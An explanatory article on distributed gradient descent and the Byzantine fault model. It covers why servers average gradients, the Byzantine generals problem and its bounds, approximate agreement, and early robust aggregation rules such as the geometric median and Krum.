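# The Byzantine fault model in distributed gradient descent and why averaging fails under it

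## How distributed gradient descent works and why it averages

Distributed gradient descent trains a machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine uses its own share of the data to compute a direction in which to move the model's parameters, and a server averages those directions and updates the parameters. Under the Byzantine fault model, which comes from distributed computing, some of the machines may send anything, through malfunction or malice, and a plain average fails. Engineers still had good reasons to average, and those reasons start with how a single machine trains a model.

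### Loss, gradient and learning rate

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Together they form a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, and in a large neural network $d$ runs into the billions. A loss function compares the model's prediction for one example with the correct answer and returns a number, larger the worse the prediction. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over all $N$ training examples small:

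$$Q(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(x).$$

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, call this average the empirical risk. Nobody can directly compute the expected loss on new examples from the same source, so the empirical risk stands in for it.

The gradient $\nabla Q(x)$ is a vector of $d$ slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

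$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\,\nabla Q(x_t).$$

The positive number $\gamma$ is the learning rate, or step size. If it is too large, the step overshoots the minimum, and if it is too small, training is very slow.

Computing $\nabla Q$ exactly requires a pass through all $N$ examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, which goes back to the statisticians Robbins and Monro, instead uses one randomly drawn example or a small random batch (a mini-batch). This gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning that its average over all possible draws is the true gradient. Bottou and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller set. The exact gradient takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set and comes out the same, while the stochastic method takes no more than before. Real data rarely contain exact copies, but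 they contain a lot of near-repetition.

With a fixed learning rate, the parameters approach the minimum and then jitter around it, because the gradient estimates are noisy. For strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point), the bound that Bottou and colleagues prove leaves a residual gap proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient estimate. A smaller learning rate shrinks the gap but slows progress. A mini-batch of $b$ examples shrinks it by dividing the variance by $b$, but takes $b$ times as much computation, so on a single processor the two remedies are about equally efficient. The reason to distribute the work is that many machines can do the $b$ computations at the same time, which makes the mini-batch more attractive.

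### One round of training

Usually, $n$ workers compute gradients and one parameter server holds $x$. Training proceeds in rounds, and round $t$ goes as follows in the notation of *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017).

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $x_t$ to all the workers.
2. Worker $i$ draws a batch from its share of the data, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch at $x_t$, and sends the result back as a vector $V_i$ of $d$ numbers.
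3. The server applies an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns $n$ vectors into one, and updates the parameters:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\,F(V_1,\dots,V_n).$$

Then the server broadcasts $x_{t+1}$ and the next round begins. In ordinary training $F$ is the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i$. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) describe the same loop in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* and also give the simple average as the classical rule.

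These rounds are synchronous, so the server waits for its workers before it updates. Some earlier systems did not wait, and their workers often computed gradients for parameters that the server had already replaced. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2017) argues for waiting because, if every gradient is computed at the same $x_t$, the round is a true mini-batch step whose batch size is the sum of the workers' batch sizes. For example, *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes eight GPUs that each process 65,536 tokens (word fragments) between updates, so each step uses 524,288 tokens.

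The server must wait for the slowest worker before each update. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* proposes adding a few backup workers to reduce this delay. The server uses $N+b$ workers, updates as soon as any $N$ gradients have arrived, and drops the rest. So even plain averaging systems sometimes discard a worker's vector, but they do so because it is late, regardless of its contents. Blanchard and colleagues instead count a vector that never arrives as zero.

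### Why the server takes the mean

There are two arguments for the mean, and it is worth keeping them apart, because they need different assumptions.

One reason averaging works is that the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Suppose the $N$ examples are split evenly across the workers and each worker computes the gradient over its entire share. The average of the local gradients is then exactly the gradient over all $N$ examples, and it tends to the gradient of the expected loss as $N$ grows, as Chen, Su and Xu (2017) write out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The equality requires no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds even for heterogeneous data, where the distribution differs between workers and the local gradients may point in different directions. If the shares are unequal, it still holds when the server weights each gradient by the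 size of the worker's share.

The other argument is about noise, and it applies when workers use random batches. Let $g = \nabla Q(x_t)$ be the true gradient, and write each worker's vector as $V_i = g + e_i$, where $e_i$ is that worker's sampling error. Assume that the errors average to zero (the estimates are unbiased), that they are independent of one another, and that each has variance $\mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2 = \sigma^2$. The mean is then unbiased too. For its variance, expand the square:

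$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i - g\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\langle e_i, e_j\rangle = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The double sum has $n^2$ terms. Those with $i \neq j$ vanish because the expected inner product of two independent errors is the inner product of their expectations, which is zero. The $n$ terms with $i=j$ remain, and each equals $\sigma^2$. *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches* (Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2010) gives this derivation for the examples within a batch, and the algebra is the same for workers. The typical error falls as $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so it is ten times smaller with a hundred workers than with one.

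For any fixed weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, the weighted sum of the workers' vectors is still unbiased, and its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. The server weights the vectors equally because this variance is smallest when every $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$. At the extreme, a server that used only one worker's vector would be back at variance $\sigma^2$. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, state that using a single gradient can take up to $n$ times as many steps as averaging, and they describe averaging as optimal when the system is synchronous and no worker is faulty.

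The benefit of the smaller variance depends on the problem. Dekel and colleagues compare $k$ machines with one hypothetical machine that is $k$ times as fast. If the $k$ machines train without communicating, the bound on their total excess loss is worse than the fast machine's by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$. If they average their gradients, the leading term of the bound matches that of the fast machine. This result is for smooth convex losses, which deep networks do not have. Bottou and colleagues add that, in practice, the learning rate cannot keep growing in proportion to the batch size, so doubling the number of workers does not always halve the number of rounds.

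### A round with five honest workers

An honest worker is one that follows the protocol and sends the gradient it computed. Take $n = 5$ honest workers and a model with only two parameters. In some round the server receives these vectors:

| Worker | Vector $V_i$ | Difference from the mean | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, −0.5) | 0.25 |
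| 3 | (2, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 5 | (1, 1.5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first entries add up to 5 and the second entries to 7.5, so the mean is (1, 1.5). If the current parameters are $x_t = (3, 2)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the server computes $x_{t+1} = (3, 2) - 0.1\cdot(1, 1.5) = (2.9, 1.85)$ and broadcasts $x_{t+1}$.

The spread in the table indicates how far to trust the result. The squared distances add up to 3, and dividing by $n - 1 = 4$ gives the usual estimate of the variance of one worker's vector, 0.75. The variance of the mean is then about $0.75/5 = 0.15$. Taking square roots, a single worker's vector is typically about 0.87 from the true gradient, and the average of five is about 0.39 from it. Chen and colleagues note that the mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the given vectors, so no other point gives a total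 as low as 3. From the point (1, 1), for example, the sum would be 4.25.

Worker 4's vector alone would leave the first parameter unchanged, while worker 3's would move it twice as far as the mean does. The vectors differ because the workers drew different batches, and both workers computed them correctly. The five vectors alone would give the server no evidence that either worker is faulty.

### The same average without a server, and on phones

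Data centres often no longer use a central server for training, but they still average the gradients. *Parallax* (2018) compares two architectures, the parameter server and all-reduce. In all-reduce, the machines add up their gradients among themselves, and every machine ends up with the total. The teaching version in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses two short loops. The first adds every device's vector to the one on the first device, and the second copies the sum back to all of them. Each machine keeps a full copy of the model and applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

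Faster versions split the addition among the machines. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes all-reduce as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. With the five vectors above, reduce-scatter could leave one machine with the total of the first entries, 5, and another with the total of the second entries, 7.5. All-gather then sends both totals to every machine, and each divides them by five to get the average, (1, 1.5). With a real gradient, every machine adds up a slice of the entries. The slices are large because a model with a billion parameters produces 4 GB of gradients per machine in every iteration, according to *The Big Send-off* (2025).

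Machines often exchange gradients in a ring, with each machine passing data only to its neighbour. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), a paper on modelling oil reservoirs, gives the traffic for a gradient of $M$ bytes as $2(n-1)M/n$ bytes per machine. For eight machines and a 4 GB gradient, that is 7 GB each, and it stays below 8 GB however many machines join. A single server would have to receive $n$ full gradients every round. The same paper trains with PyTorch's standard data-parallel tool, and its update rule is the server update given earlier, with $F$ as the mean.

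The optimizer (the part of the program that turns gradients into updates) keeps extra numbers for each parameter. For very large models, engineers often divide these numbers among the machines to save memory. Each machine then needs only its own slice of the summed gradient, so, as *SCAPE* (2026) explains, the system can stop after the reduce-scatter, which still adds up the gradients from all the machines.

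Phones are a different setting, and there the average takes another form. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning, in which the data stay on people's devices and only model updates travel to the server. Some people type far more than others, so the server weights phone $k$ by $N_k/N$, its share of all the examples. If every phone sends a gradient $g_k$, the update is

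$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,g_k = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,(x_t - \gamma g_k).$$

The two sides are equal because the weights add up to 1. On the right, each phone takes the gradient step itself and the server averages the resulting models. Federated averaging extends this by letting each phone take many steps on its own data before sending its model to the server. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient every round.

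After several local steps, though, the average is no longer a gradient step, and the two arguments for the mean no longer apply as they stand. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points and averaged their parameters, and the averaged network performed badly. When both networks started from the same point and trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging also starts every phone from the same point, $x_t$, in each round, but the evidence that averaging works in this case is experimental.

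### What the average takes for granted

Both arguments for the mean depend on every $V_i$ being a genuine gradient estimate. The calculus argument requires each vector to be the gradient of the loss on that worker's data. The variance formula requires each error $e_i$ to come from random sampling, with mean zero and no correlation with the other errors. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that ran correctly on the data it was given. McMahan and colleagues list clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a deployed system, but place them outside the scope of their work.

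The server cannot easily check the $d$ numbers it receives from a machine, because it does not receive the calculation behind them. It could repeat the calculation, but then it would be doing the work it had handed out. Blanchard and colleagues reject a similar remedy, in which every machine processes the same sample, for that reason. All-reduce can hide even more. In the tree-shaped version that Dekel and colleagues describe, each machine adds its own vector to those of its children and passes on only the sum, so the machine at the root never receives most of the individual vectors. Averaging relies on every machine having computed its numbers as instructed. That assumption may look safe in a data centre under one owner, but it looks less safe in a system like *Agora* (2026), which trains language models over the internet with machines that anyone may contribute, and which also combines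 their work by a weighted average. In all these systems, a machine that did not follow its instructions still gets its full weight in the result.

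## The Byzantine fault in distributed computing

A fault model specifies which kinds of machine failure a design must tolerate. In the crash model, a machine works correctly until it stops for good. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this assumption as a computer that "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". A lost message counts as a fault of the line, since the sender computed the right value and sent it. A machine with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. It may stop, send a wrong but plausible value, work correctly for an hour and then go wrong, or send different values to different recipients. The last behaviour is called equivocation, and most of the early theory is about it.

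The Byzantine fault model has $n$ machines, of which at most $m$ are faulty, and nobody knows which. (In gradient descent, the bound on faulty workers is $f$ instead of $m$.) The nonfaulty machines run their algorithm correctly, and the faulty ones can send anything. An algorithm tolerates $m$ Byzantine faults if its guarantee holds whichever $m$ machines are faulty and whatever they send. Such an algorithm also tolerates $m$ crashes, since a faulty machine may send nothing, but an algorithm that tolerates $m$ crashes may not tolerate $m$ Byzantine faults.

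A recipient may not be able to tell these faults apart. If nothing has arrived by the deadline, the sender may have crashed, the line may have failed, or a Byzantine sender may be withholding the message. For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues count a failed line between two processors as a failure of one of the two, so $m$ has to cover both kinds of failure. The recipient uses a default value in place of the missing message, much as the server in Blanchard and colleagues' protocol treats a missing vector as zero. The deadline works only if delays have a known limit and the clocks roughly agree.

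### SIFT and the three clocks

The fault model came out of aviation. In the 1970s NASA was studying fuel-saving aircraft with much smaller stability margins, which would be safe only while their computers controlled them correctly. The crew could not take over from a failed computer, as they could on the jets of the time. *A case study*, a set of lecture slides on the project, gives the target as a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour on a ten-hour flight. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978), in *SIFT*, estimated that a single main processor would fail at a rate of about $10^{-4}$ per hour, 100,000 times the target. At the research institute SRI International, they designed SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), in which several processors run each task. Any processor that needs the result takes a majority vote, usually two out of three.

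Earlier engineers had worked from lists of likely failures, such as a wire stuck at one or at zero. Wensley and colleagues thought integrated circuits had become too complex for this, so they distinguished only between failed and nonfailed units. Their target failure rate was also too small to measure by testing, so they had to prove that the system was reliable. They could exclude a behaviour from the proof only if they could show that it was improbable enough. The clocks therefore had to survive the worst possible behaviour of a failed part, even if it seemed "unrealistically malicious". Even without expecting sabotage, the engineers had to assume the worst because they could not estimate how likely the strange failures were.

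This reasoning depends on the need for extremely high reliability. Lamport and colleagues accept that milder assumptions about faults reduce the resources a system needs, and they reject those assumptions only where that level of reliability is required.

Voting on results requires the processors to be working on the same step, so their clocks must stay close together. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which read the other two and set itself to the median of the three values. Wensley and colleagues showed that this method can fail with only one faulty clock, even though the median is then always a good clock's value or lies between two good values. The failure occurs when the faulty clock gives different readings to the other two. As an illustration, suppose that good clock B stands at 0, good clock A is slightly ahead at 2, and C is faulty. If A reads C as 3, A stays at 2,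 the median of 0, 2 and 3. If B reads C as −1, B stays at 0, the median of −1, 0 and 2. Neither good clock corrects itself, so they drift apart until the system fails.

This fault can arise by accident. If C's pulse is badly degraded, small differences between the circuits that detect it can be enough for A and B to read it at different times. Wensley and colleagues report that no algorithm can synchronise three clocks if one of them may fail arbitrarily, and they give an algorithm for four clocks.

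### Averages that differ

SIFT had the same problem with sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit that the project had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would deal with all of these. They write in the introduction that, without faults, it is usually enough for the processors to exchange values and "compute some kind of average". A faulty processor breaks this method because it may report different values to different processors, which then calculate different averages.

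They object that the averages disagree, and their remedy, which they call interactive consistency, addresses only that. It requires all nonfaulty processors to end up with the same list of $n$ values, one for every processor. The entry for each nonfaulty processor must be its true value, while the entry for a faulty processor may be anything. If the nonfaulty processors then apply the same function to the list, they get exactly the same answer.

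That answer can still be bad. If the function is the mean, the faulty processor's arbitrary entry counts as much as any other. A trusted server removes the disagreement, since only one machine computes the average, but the average still includes the bad entry.

Lamport often gets the credit for inventing the problem, but he calls this unfair in *The Writings of Leslie Lamport*, an annotated list of his papers last revised in 2024. According to his notes there on the 1980 paper, the people working on SIFT had formulated the problem before he arrived at SRI. He had come across arbitrary failures separately and does not know which discovery was earlier. Shostak found the solution for four processors and the general impossibility proof, Pease found the solution for $3m+1$ processors, and Lamport contributed the solution that uses signatures. Lamport also wrote the first draft, which Shostak disliked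 so much that he rewrote it completely. Lamport warns that his memory is unreliable. He also notes that his own 1978 paper on arbitrary failures considered real malice, while other work used malice as a metaphor for unpredictable failure, so the two readings of the fault are about equally old.

The term "Byzantine" dates from a 1982 paper, and Lamport wrote in his notes on the paper that introducing the new name was the main reason for writing it. He believed the well-known dining philosophers puzzle had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for this problem too. He took the generals from an older puzzle, the Chinese Generals Problem, in which two generals must agree whether to attack but can communicate only through messengers who may never arrive. In Lamport's version, the messages arrive but some of the generals are traitors. He originally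 made the generals Albanian, but changed them after Jack Goldberg, one of the SIFT authors, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

### What the loyal generals need

Several divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general. The generals exchange their opinions by messenger and must settle on a plan. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

- **A.** The loyal generals all decide on the same plan.
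- **B.** A few traitors cannot bring the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" does not define a bad plan. To satisfy condition B, it relies on a robust method of combining the generals' opinions, such as a majority vote between attack and retreat. If two of nine generals are traitors, they can reverse the majority of the seven loyal generals only if those seven split four to three, in which case neither plan was clearly bad. This argument depends on there being only two options, because a traitor can do no more than vote for one of them. If the generals averaged numbers instead, a traitor could send a number as large as he liked.

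Most of the paper is about getting the same opinions to everyone. For A, all loyal generals must use the same value for each general's opinion. For B, a loyal general's opinion must reach the others unaltered. Both requirements concern one sender at a time, so Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commander who sends an order to $n-1$ lieutenants. The two interactive consistency conditions are:

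- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that he sent.

Each general takes a turn as commander and sends the order "use this value as my opinion". IC1 follows from IC2 when the commander is loyal, so it adds a requirement only when he is a traitor. The danger then is that he sends different values to different generals.

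### Two situations that look the same

Three generals cannot satisfy both conditions if one of them may be a traitor and they use only oral messages. An oral message is one whose contents the sender completely controls, like an ordinary message between computers.

In the first situation, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By IC2, Lieutenant 1 must attack.

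In the second situation, the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has now received the same messages as before, an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants have obeyed different orders, which violates IC1.

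More rounds of messages do not help, because Pease and colleagues prove the impossibility even for an infinite number of rounds. Lamport and colleagues refer to that proof and tell readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like the one above, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

The limit for larger armies follows from the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose some method could cope with two traitors among six generals. Three generals could then use it by each simulating two of the six. If one of the three were a traitor, at most two of the six simulated generals would be traitors, so the method would work, which contradicts the result for three generals. The same argument rules out a method for $m$ traitors among $3m$ or fewer generals. With oral messages, there must therefore be at least $3m+1$ generals, so more than two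 thirds must be loyal.

Three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, cannot reach even approximate agreement. Lamport and colleagues show this with a commander who orders a time of attack. The loyal lieutenants need only act within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he gave. If three generals could do this, they could also agree on an exact order. The commander would send 1:00 for "attack" and 2:00 for "retreat". A lieutenant whose time came out at 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time was 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other and copy his decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either. Since the lieutenants' times are at most ten minutes apart, one cannot decide to attack while the other decides to retreat. This would give three generals an exact order, which is impossible,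 so they cannot agree on an approximate time either.

### Four generals

The algorithm OM(1) (OM stands for "oral message") works for four generals when one of them is a traitor. It assumes that every message sent arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient can detect a missing message.

1. The commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
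3. Each lieutenant now has three orders, one directly from the commander and two by report. He obeys the majority, with "retreat" as the default if a message is missing or there is no majority.

The table shows one case with a traitorous lieutenant and one with a traitorous commander. The three entries in each list are the orders attributed to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3.

| Traitor | List of Lieutenant 1 | List of Lieutenant 2 | List of Lieutenant 3 | Loyal lieutenants |
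|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3; the commander orders an attack | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | (traitor) | attack |
| Commander; he sends attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack, retreat, attack | attack |

In the first row, the traitor sends one false report, but the commander's true order still has a majority. In the second, the commander sends conflicting orders but takes no part in step 2. All three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they hold the same list, and any fixed rule gives them the same answer. With only two lieutenants, the list in the first row would be "attack, retreat", and the true order would have no majority.

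Four generals need nine messages, three in the first step and six in the second. For two traitors, the algorithm calls itself, so the lieutenants also check one another's reports. Seven generals then send $6 + 30 + 120 = 156$ messages to pass on a single order. For $m$ traitors, the algorithm takes $m+1$ rounds of messages, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that any solution can need that many.

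### Signed messages

The first of the two situations is possible only because Lieutenant 2 can misreport the commander's order. Suppose each general signs his messages, anyone can check the signatures, and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed without detection. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a "retreat" signed by the commander, so Lieutenant 1 sees only "attack". If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants forward them to each other, so both see the two orders and know that he is a traitor. Any fixed rule for choosing an order from the set then gives them the same one. The signed algorithm works with any number of traitors, though the problem is only meaningful if at least two generals are loyal.

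According to the notes on the 1980 paper, however, $2m+1$ processors are enough with signatures. The difference is probably due to the vote that follows. Signatures show who sent each value and give everyone the same list, but they don't show that the values are right, so a majority vote over the list is sound only if more than half of its entries come from good processors. A limit of one half also applies when a server combines gradients.

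Signatures can require very little computation if the faults are accidental. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by $P$, a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor without the secret number would produce the right signature with probability about $1/P$. Real cryptography is necessary only against an intelligent adversary. Lamport complains in his notes that most people missed this point. They rejected the signed algorithms as too computationally demanding and used $3m+1$ processors where fewer would have been enough.

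### Agreement on numbers

Processors often do not need to agree exactly on a real number such as a clock reading or a sensor value. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) sets two conditions for this case. The outputs of the nonfaulty processors must lie within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of one another (agreement), and each of these outputs must lie between the smallest and largest starting values of the nonfaulty processors (validity). Validity gives condition B an exact meaning for numbers.

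Their method still averages, but it discards the extremes first. In each round, every processor sends its current value to all the others and collects $n$ values, with a default for any that are missing. It drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest. From the rest, it takes the smallest and every $m$-th value after that, and uses their mean as its value for the next round.

For example, suppose three good processors hold 10, 12 and 16, and a faulty fourth equivocates by sending 100 to the first, −50 to the second and 13 to the third.

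| Processor | Values received | Plain mean | Mean after dropping the largest and smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 12, 16, 100 | 34.5 | 14 |
| 2 | −50, 10, 12, 16 | −3 | 11 |
| 3 | 10, 12, 13, 16 | 12.75 | 12.5 |

The three good values initially span a range of 6. After one round of plain averaging, they span 37.5, and two of them are outside the original range. If the extremes are removed before averaging, the good values span 3 and all stay within the original range.

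Every value that survives the trimming lies within the range of the good values. If a surviving value were below every good value, the $m$ values dropped from the bottom would be too, so at least $m+1$ values would have come from faulty processors, but only $m$ processors are faulty. The same argument applies at the top. The faulty processor still has some influence, since the mean of the three good values is about 12.7 and the processors end the round at 14, 11 and 12.5. But it cannot push any processor outside the range of values that the good processors reported.

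The gap between the good processors' values shrinks in every round by a factor of at least $\lfloor (n-2m-1)/m \rfloor + 1$, which is 2 for four processors with one fault and 8 for ten processors with one fault. The method needs $n \geq 3m+1$, the same as exact agreement, but it is simpler and also extends to asynchronous systems, which have no limit on delays. In those systems nobody can tell a slow processor from a dead one, and no algorithm that is sure to finish can reach exact agreement if even one processor may be faulty. Dolev and colleagues still reach approximate agreement there by waiting for only $n-m$ values each round, but this requires $n \geq 5m+1$. Their guarantee also holds when different processors become faulty at different times, as long as no more than $m$ are faulty at once.

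### Agreement on vectors

A gradient is a vector, and a set of vectors has no largest or smallest member. One could trim each coordinate separately, but the result may not be a weighted average of the good vectors. For example, three good processors might send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a faulty one (0, 0, 0). In every coordinate the four values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Dropping the largest and the smallest leaves two zeros, so the output is (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate is within the range of the good values, but the output is not a weighted average of the good vectors, because the entries of any such average add up to 1.

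The stricter condition requires the output to lie in the convex hull of the good vectors, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Mendes and Herlihy studied this version of the problem in *Multidimensional approximate agreement in Byzantine asynchronous systems* (2013). *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2018) credits Mendes and his co-authors with the first algorithms that solve it, which work by repeatedly computing "safe areas". To find a safe area, a processor leaves out $m$ of the vectors it has received, in every possible way, forms the convex hull of the rest each time, and keeps only the points that all these hulls share. At least one of the hulls is formed entirely from good vectors, so the shared points must lie inside the hull of the good vectors.

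The safe area may be empty if there are too few processors. For example, if three vectors are at the corners of a triangle and $m = 1$, leaving out each corner in turn leaves the opposite edge, and the three edges have no point in common. According to *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023), the approach tolerates fewer than $n/(d+1)$ faulty processors for vectors with $d$ entries. A model with a million parameters would therefore need at least 1,000,002 machines to tolerate a single faulty one. In *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022) also describe the computation as exponential in both of the original solutions.

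A point inside the hull may still be a poor approximation of the average. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* compares the output with the centroid, the mean of the good vectors, and finds no bound on how much worse the existing safe-area rules can do than the best possible approximation. Its main algorithm drops the convex hull requirement and requires only that the output lie in a box around the good vectors. The point (0, 0, 0) in the example would meet this condition.

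## How the fault model was carried over to gradient descent

Machine-learning researchers first met the problem when they averaged parameter estimates from separate machines. To fit a model to a very large data set, engineers often divided the data among $n$ machines, had each compute a complete estimate of the parameters from its share, and averaged the $n$ estimates once at the end. In *Distributed Robust Learning*, Feng, Xu and Mannor (2014) objected that one bad estimate can make this average arbitrarily bad. Corrupted data on one machine, a breakdown, or a transmission error could produce such an estimate.

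They measured the weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one corrupted input can do this no matter how many inputs there are. Averaging the results of more robust methods also loses much of their robustness. Suppose each of ten machines holds an equal share of the data and runs a statistical method that withstands corruption in up to 40% of its share. If all the corrupted examples sit on one machine, corrupting just over 4% of the whole data set can ruin that machine's estimate and therefore the average.

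Feng and colleagues replaced the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the given points. The mean minimises the total squared distance, which gives remote points far more weight. If more than three quarters of the estimates lie within a distance $r$ of the true value, the geometric median lies within about $1.06\,r$ of it, wherever the other estimates are. In the example with ten machines, the breakdown point is then at least 20%. Their theorem allows some machines to return anything, so it covers Byzantine faults, but only for a single merge at the end. In gradient descent the server combines vectors in every round, and a faulty worker can send a new bad vector each time.

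### Su and Vaidya: optimization without a server

Su and Vaidya approached the problem from distributed computing in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (June 2015). They consider $n$ machines with a direct link between every two of them and no server. Machine $i$ privately holds a convex cost function $h_i(x)$ of a single number $x$. All nonfaulty machines must output the same $x$, which should ideally minimise the average of their cost functions. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits Su and Vaidya with formally stating this problem.

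No algorithm can guarantee finding the point that minimizes the honest machines' average cost if even one machine may be faulty. Suppose that three of four machines have the cost function $x^2$ and the fourth reports $(x-4)^2$. If all four are honest, the average cost is lowest at $x = 1$. If the fourth is faulty and made up its function, the average over the honest machines is lowest at $x = 0$. The other three see the same messages in both cases, so they cannot give the correct answer in both. This resembles the argument about the three generals, but here the faulty machine doesn't need to tell different machines different things, so a trusted central server would face the same difficulty.

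Su and Vaidya therefore settled for an $x$ that minimises some weighted average of the honest machines' cost functions. They showed that, if $h$ machines are honest, no algorithm can guarantee a non-zero weight to more than $h - f$ of them. Their simplest algorithm reaches that limit. Every machine sends its cost function to the others through a Byzantine agreement protocol, so that they all hold the same list of $n$ functions. For any candidate $x$, each machine computes the slopes of these functions at $x$, drops up to $f$ of the largest positive slopes and up to $f$ of the most negative, and adds up the rest. The algorithm outputs an $x$ where this sum is zero.

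In the example, the slopes at $x = 0$ are 0, 0, 0 and −8. The algorithm drops the −8 and outputs 0. If the fourth machine is honest but has unusual data, its data do not affect the result.

The second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, from July 2015, studies a way to avoid this loss. If several machines hold overlapping information, the group can drop one without losing any information. With enough redundancy, the machines can minimise the full average.

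By September 2015, Su and Vaidya had an iterative method, described in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization*, in which each machine sends one message per step. The method requires that the slopes never exceed a known bound. They now named large-scale distributed machine learning as an application, with "malicious local data managers" among the dangers. The same report treats crashes separately. If machines can only crash, every surviving machine keeps full weight and only the crashed ones may lose some, but under Byzantine faults honest machines may lose weight too.

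In 2016, Su and Vaidya published iterative algorithms at the ACM Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing (PODC). Blanchard and colleagues later called this work an important step but noted that it dealt only with one-dimensional parameter vectors. Another 2016 paper by Su and Vaidya handled several dimensions, but its machines chose among a finite set of possible states of the world, whereas gradient descent moves through a continuous space.

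### The papers of 2017

Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Stainer, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, posted *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* in March 2017. They proved that one Byzantine worker defeats any linear aggregation rule, and proposed a rule called Krum. For each vector it receives, the server adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other vectors, then uses the vector with the lowest total.

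In July, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues published a short paper at PODC, a distributed-computing conference (*Brief Announcement*, 2017). They claimed the "first provable answer" to the question of how distributed stochastic gradient descent can tolerate $f$ Byzantine workers. In December they presented the work at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), with added experiments. The March and July versions gave stalled processes and biased distribution of the data as examples of what causes Byzantine failures in practice. The December abstract expanded the list to include software bugs, network delays, biases in local data sets and "attackers trying to compromise the entire system".

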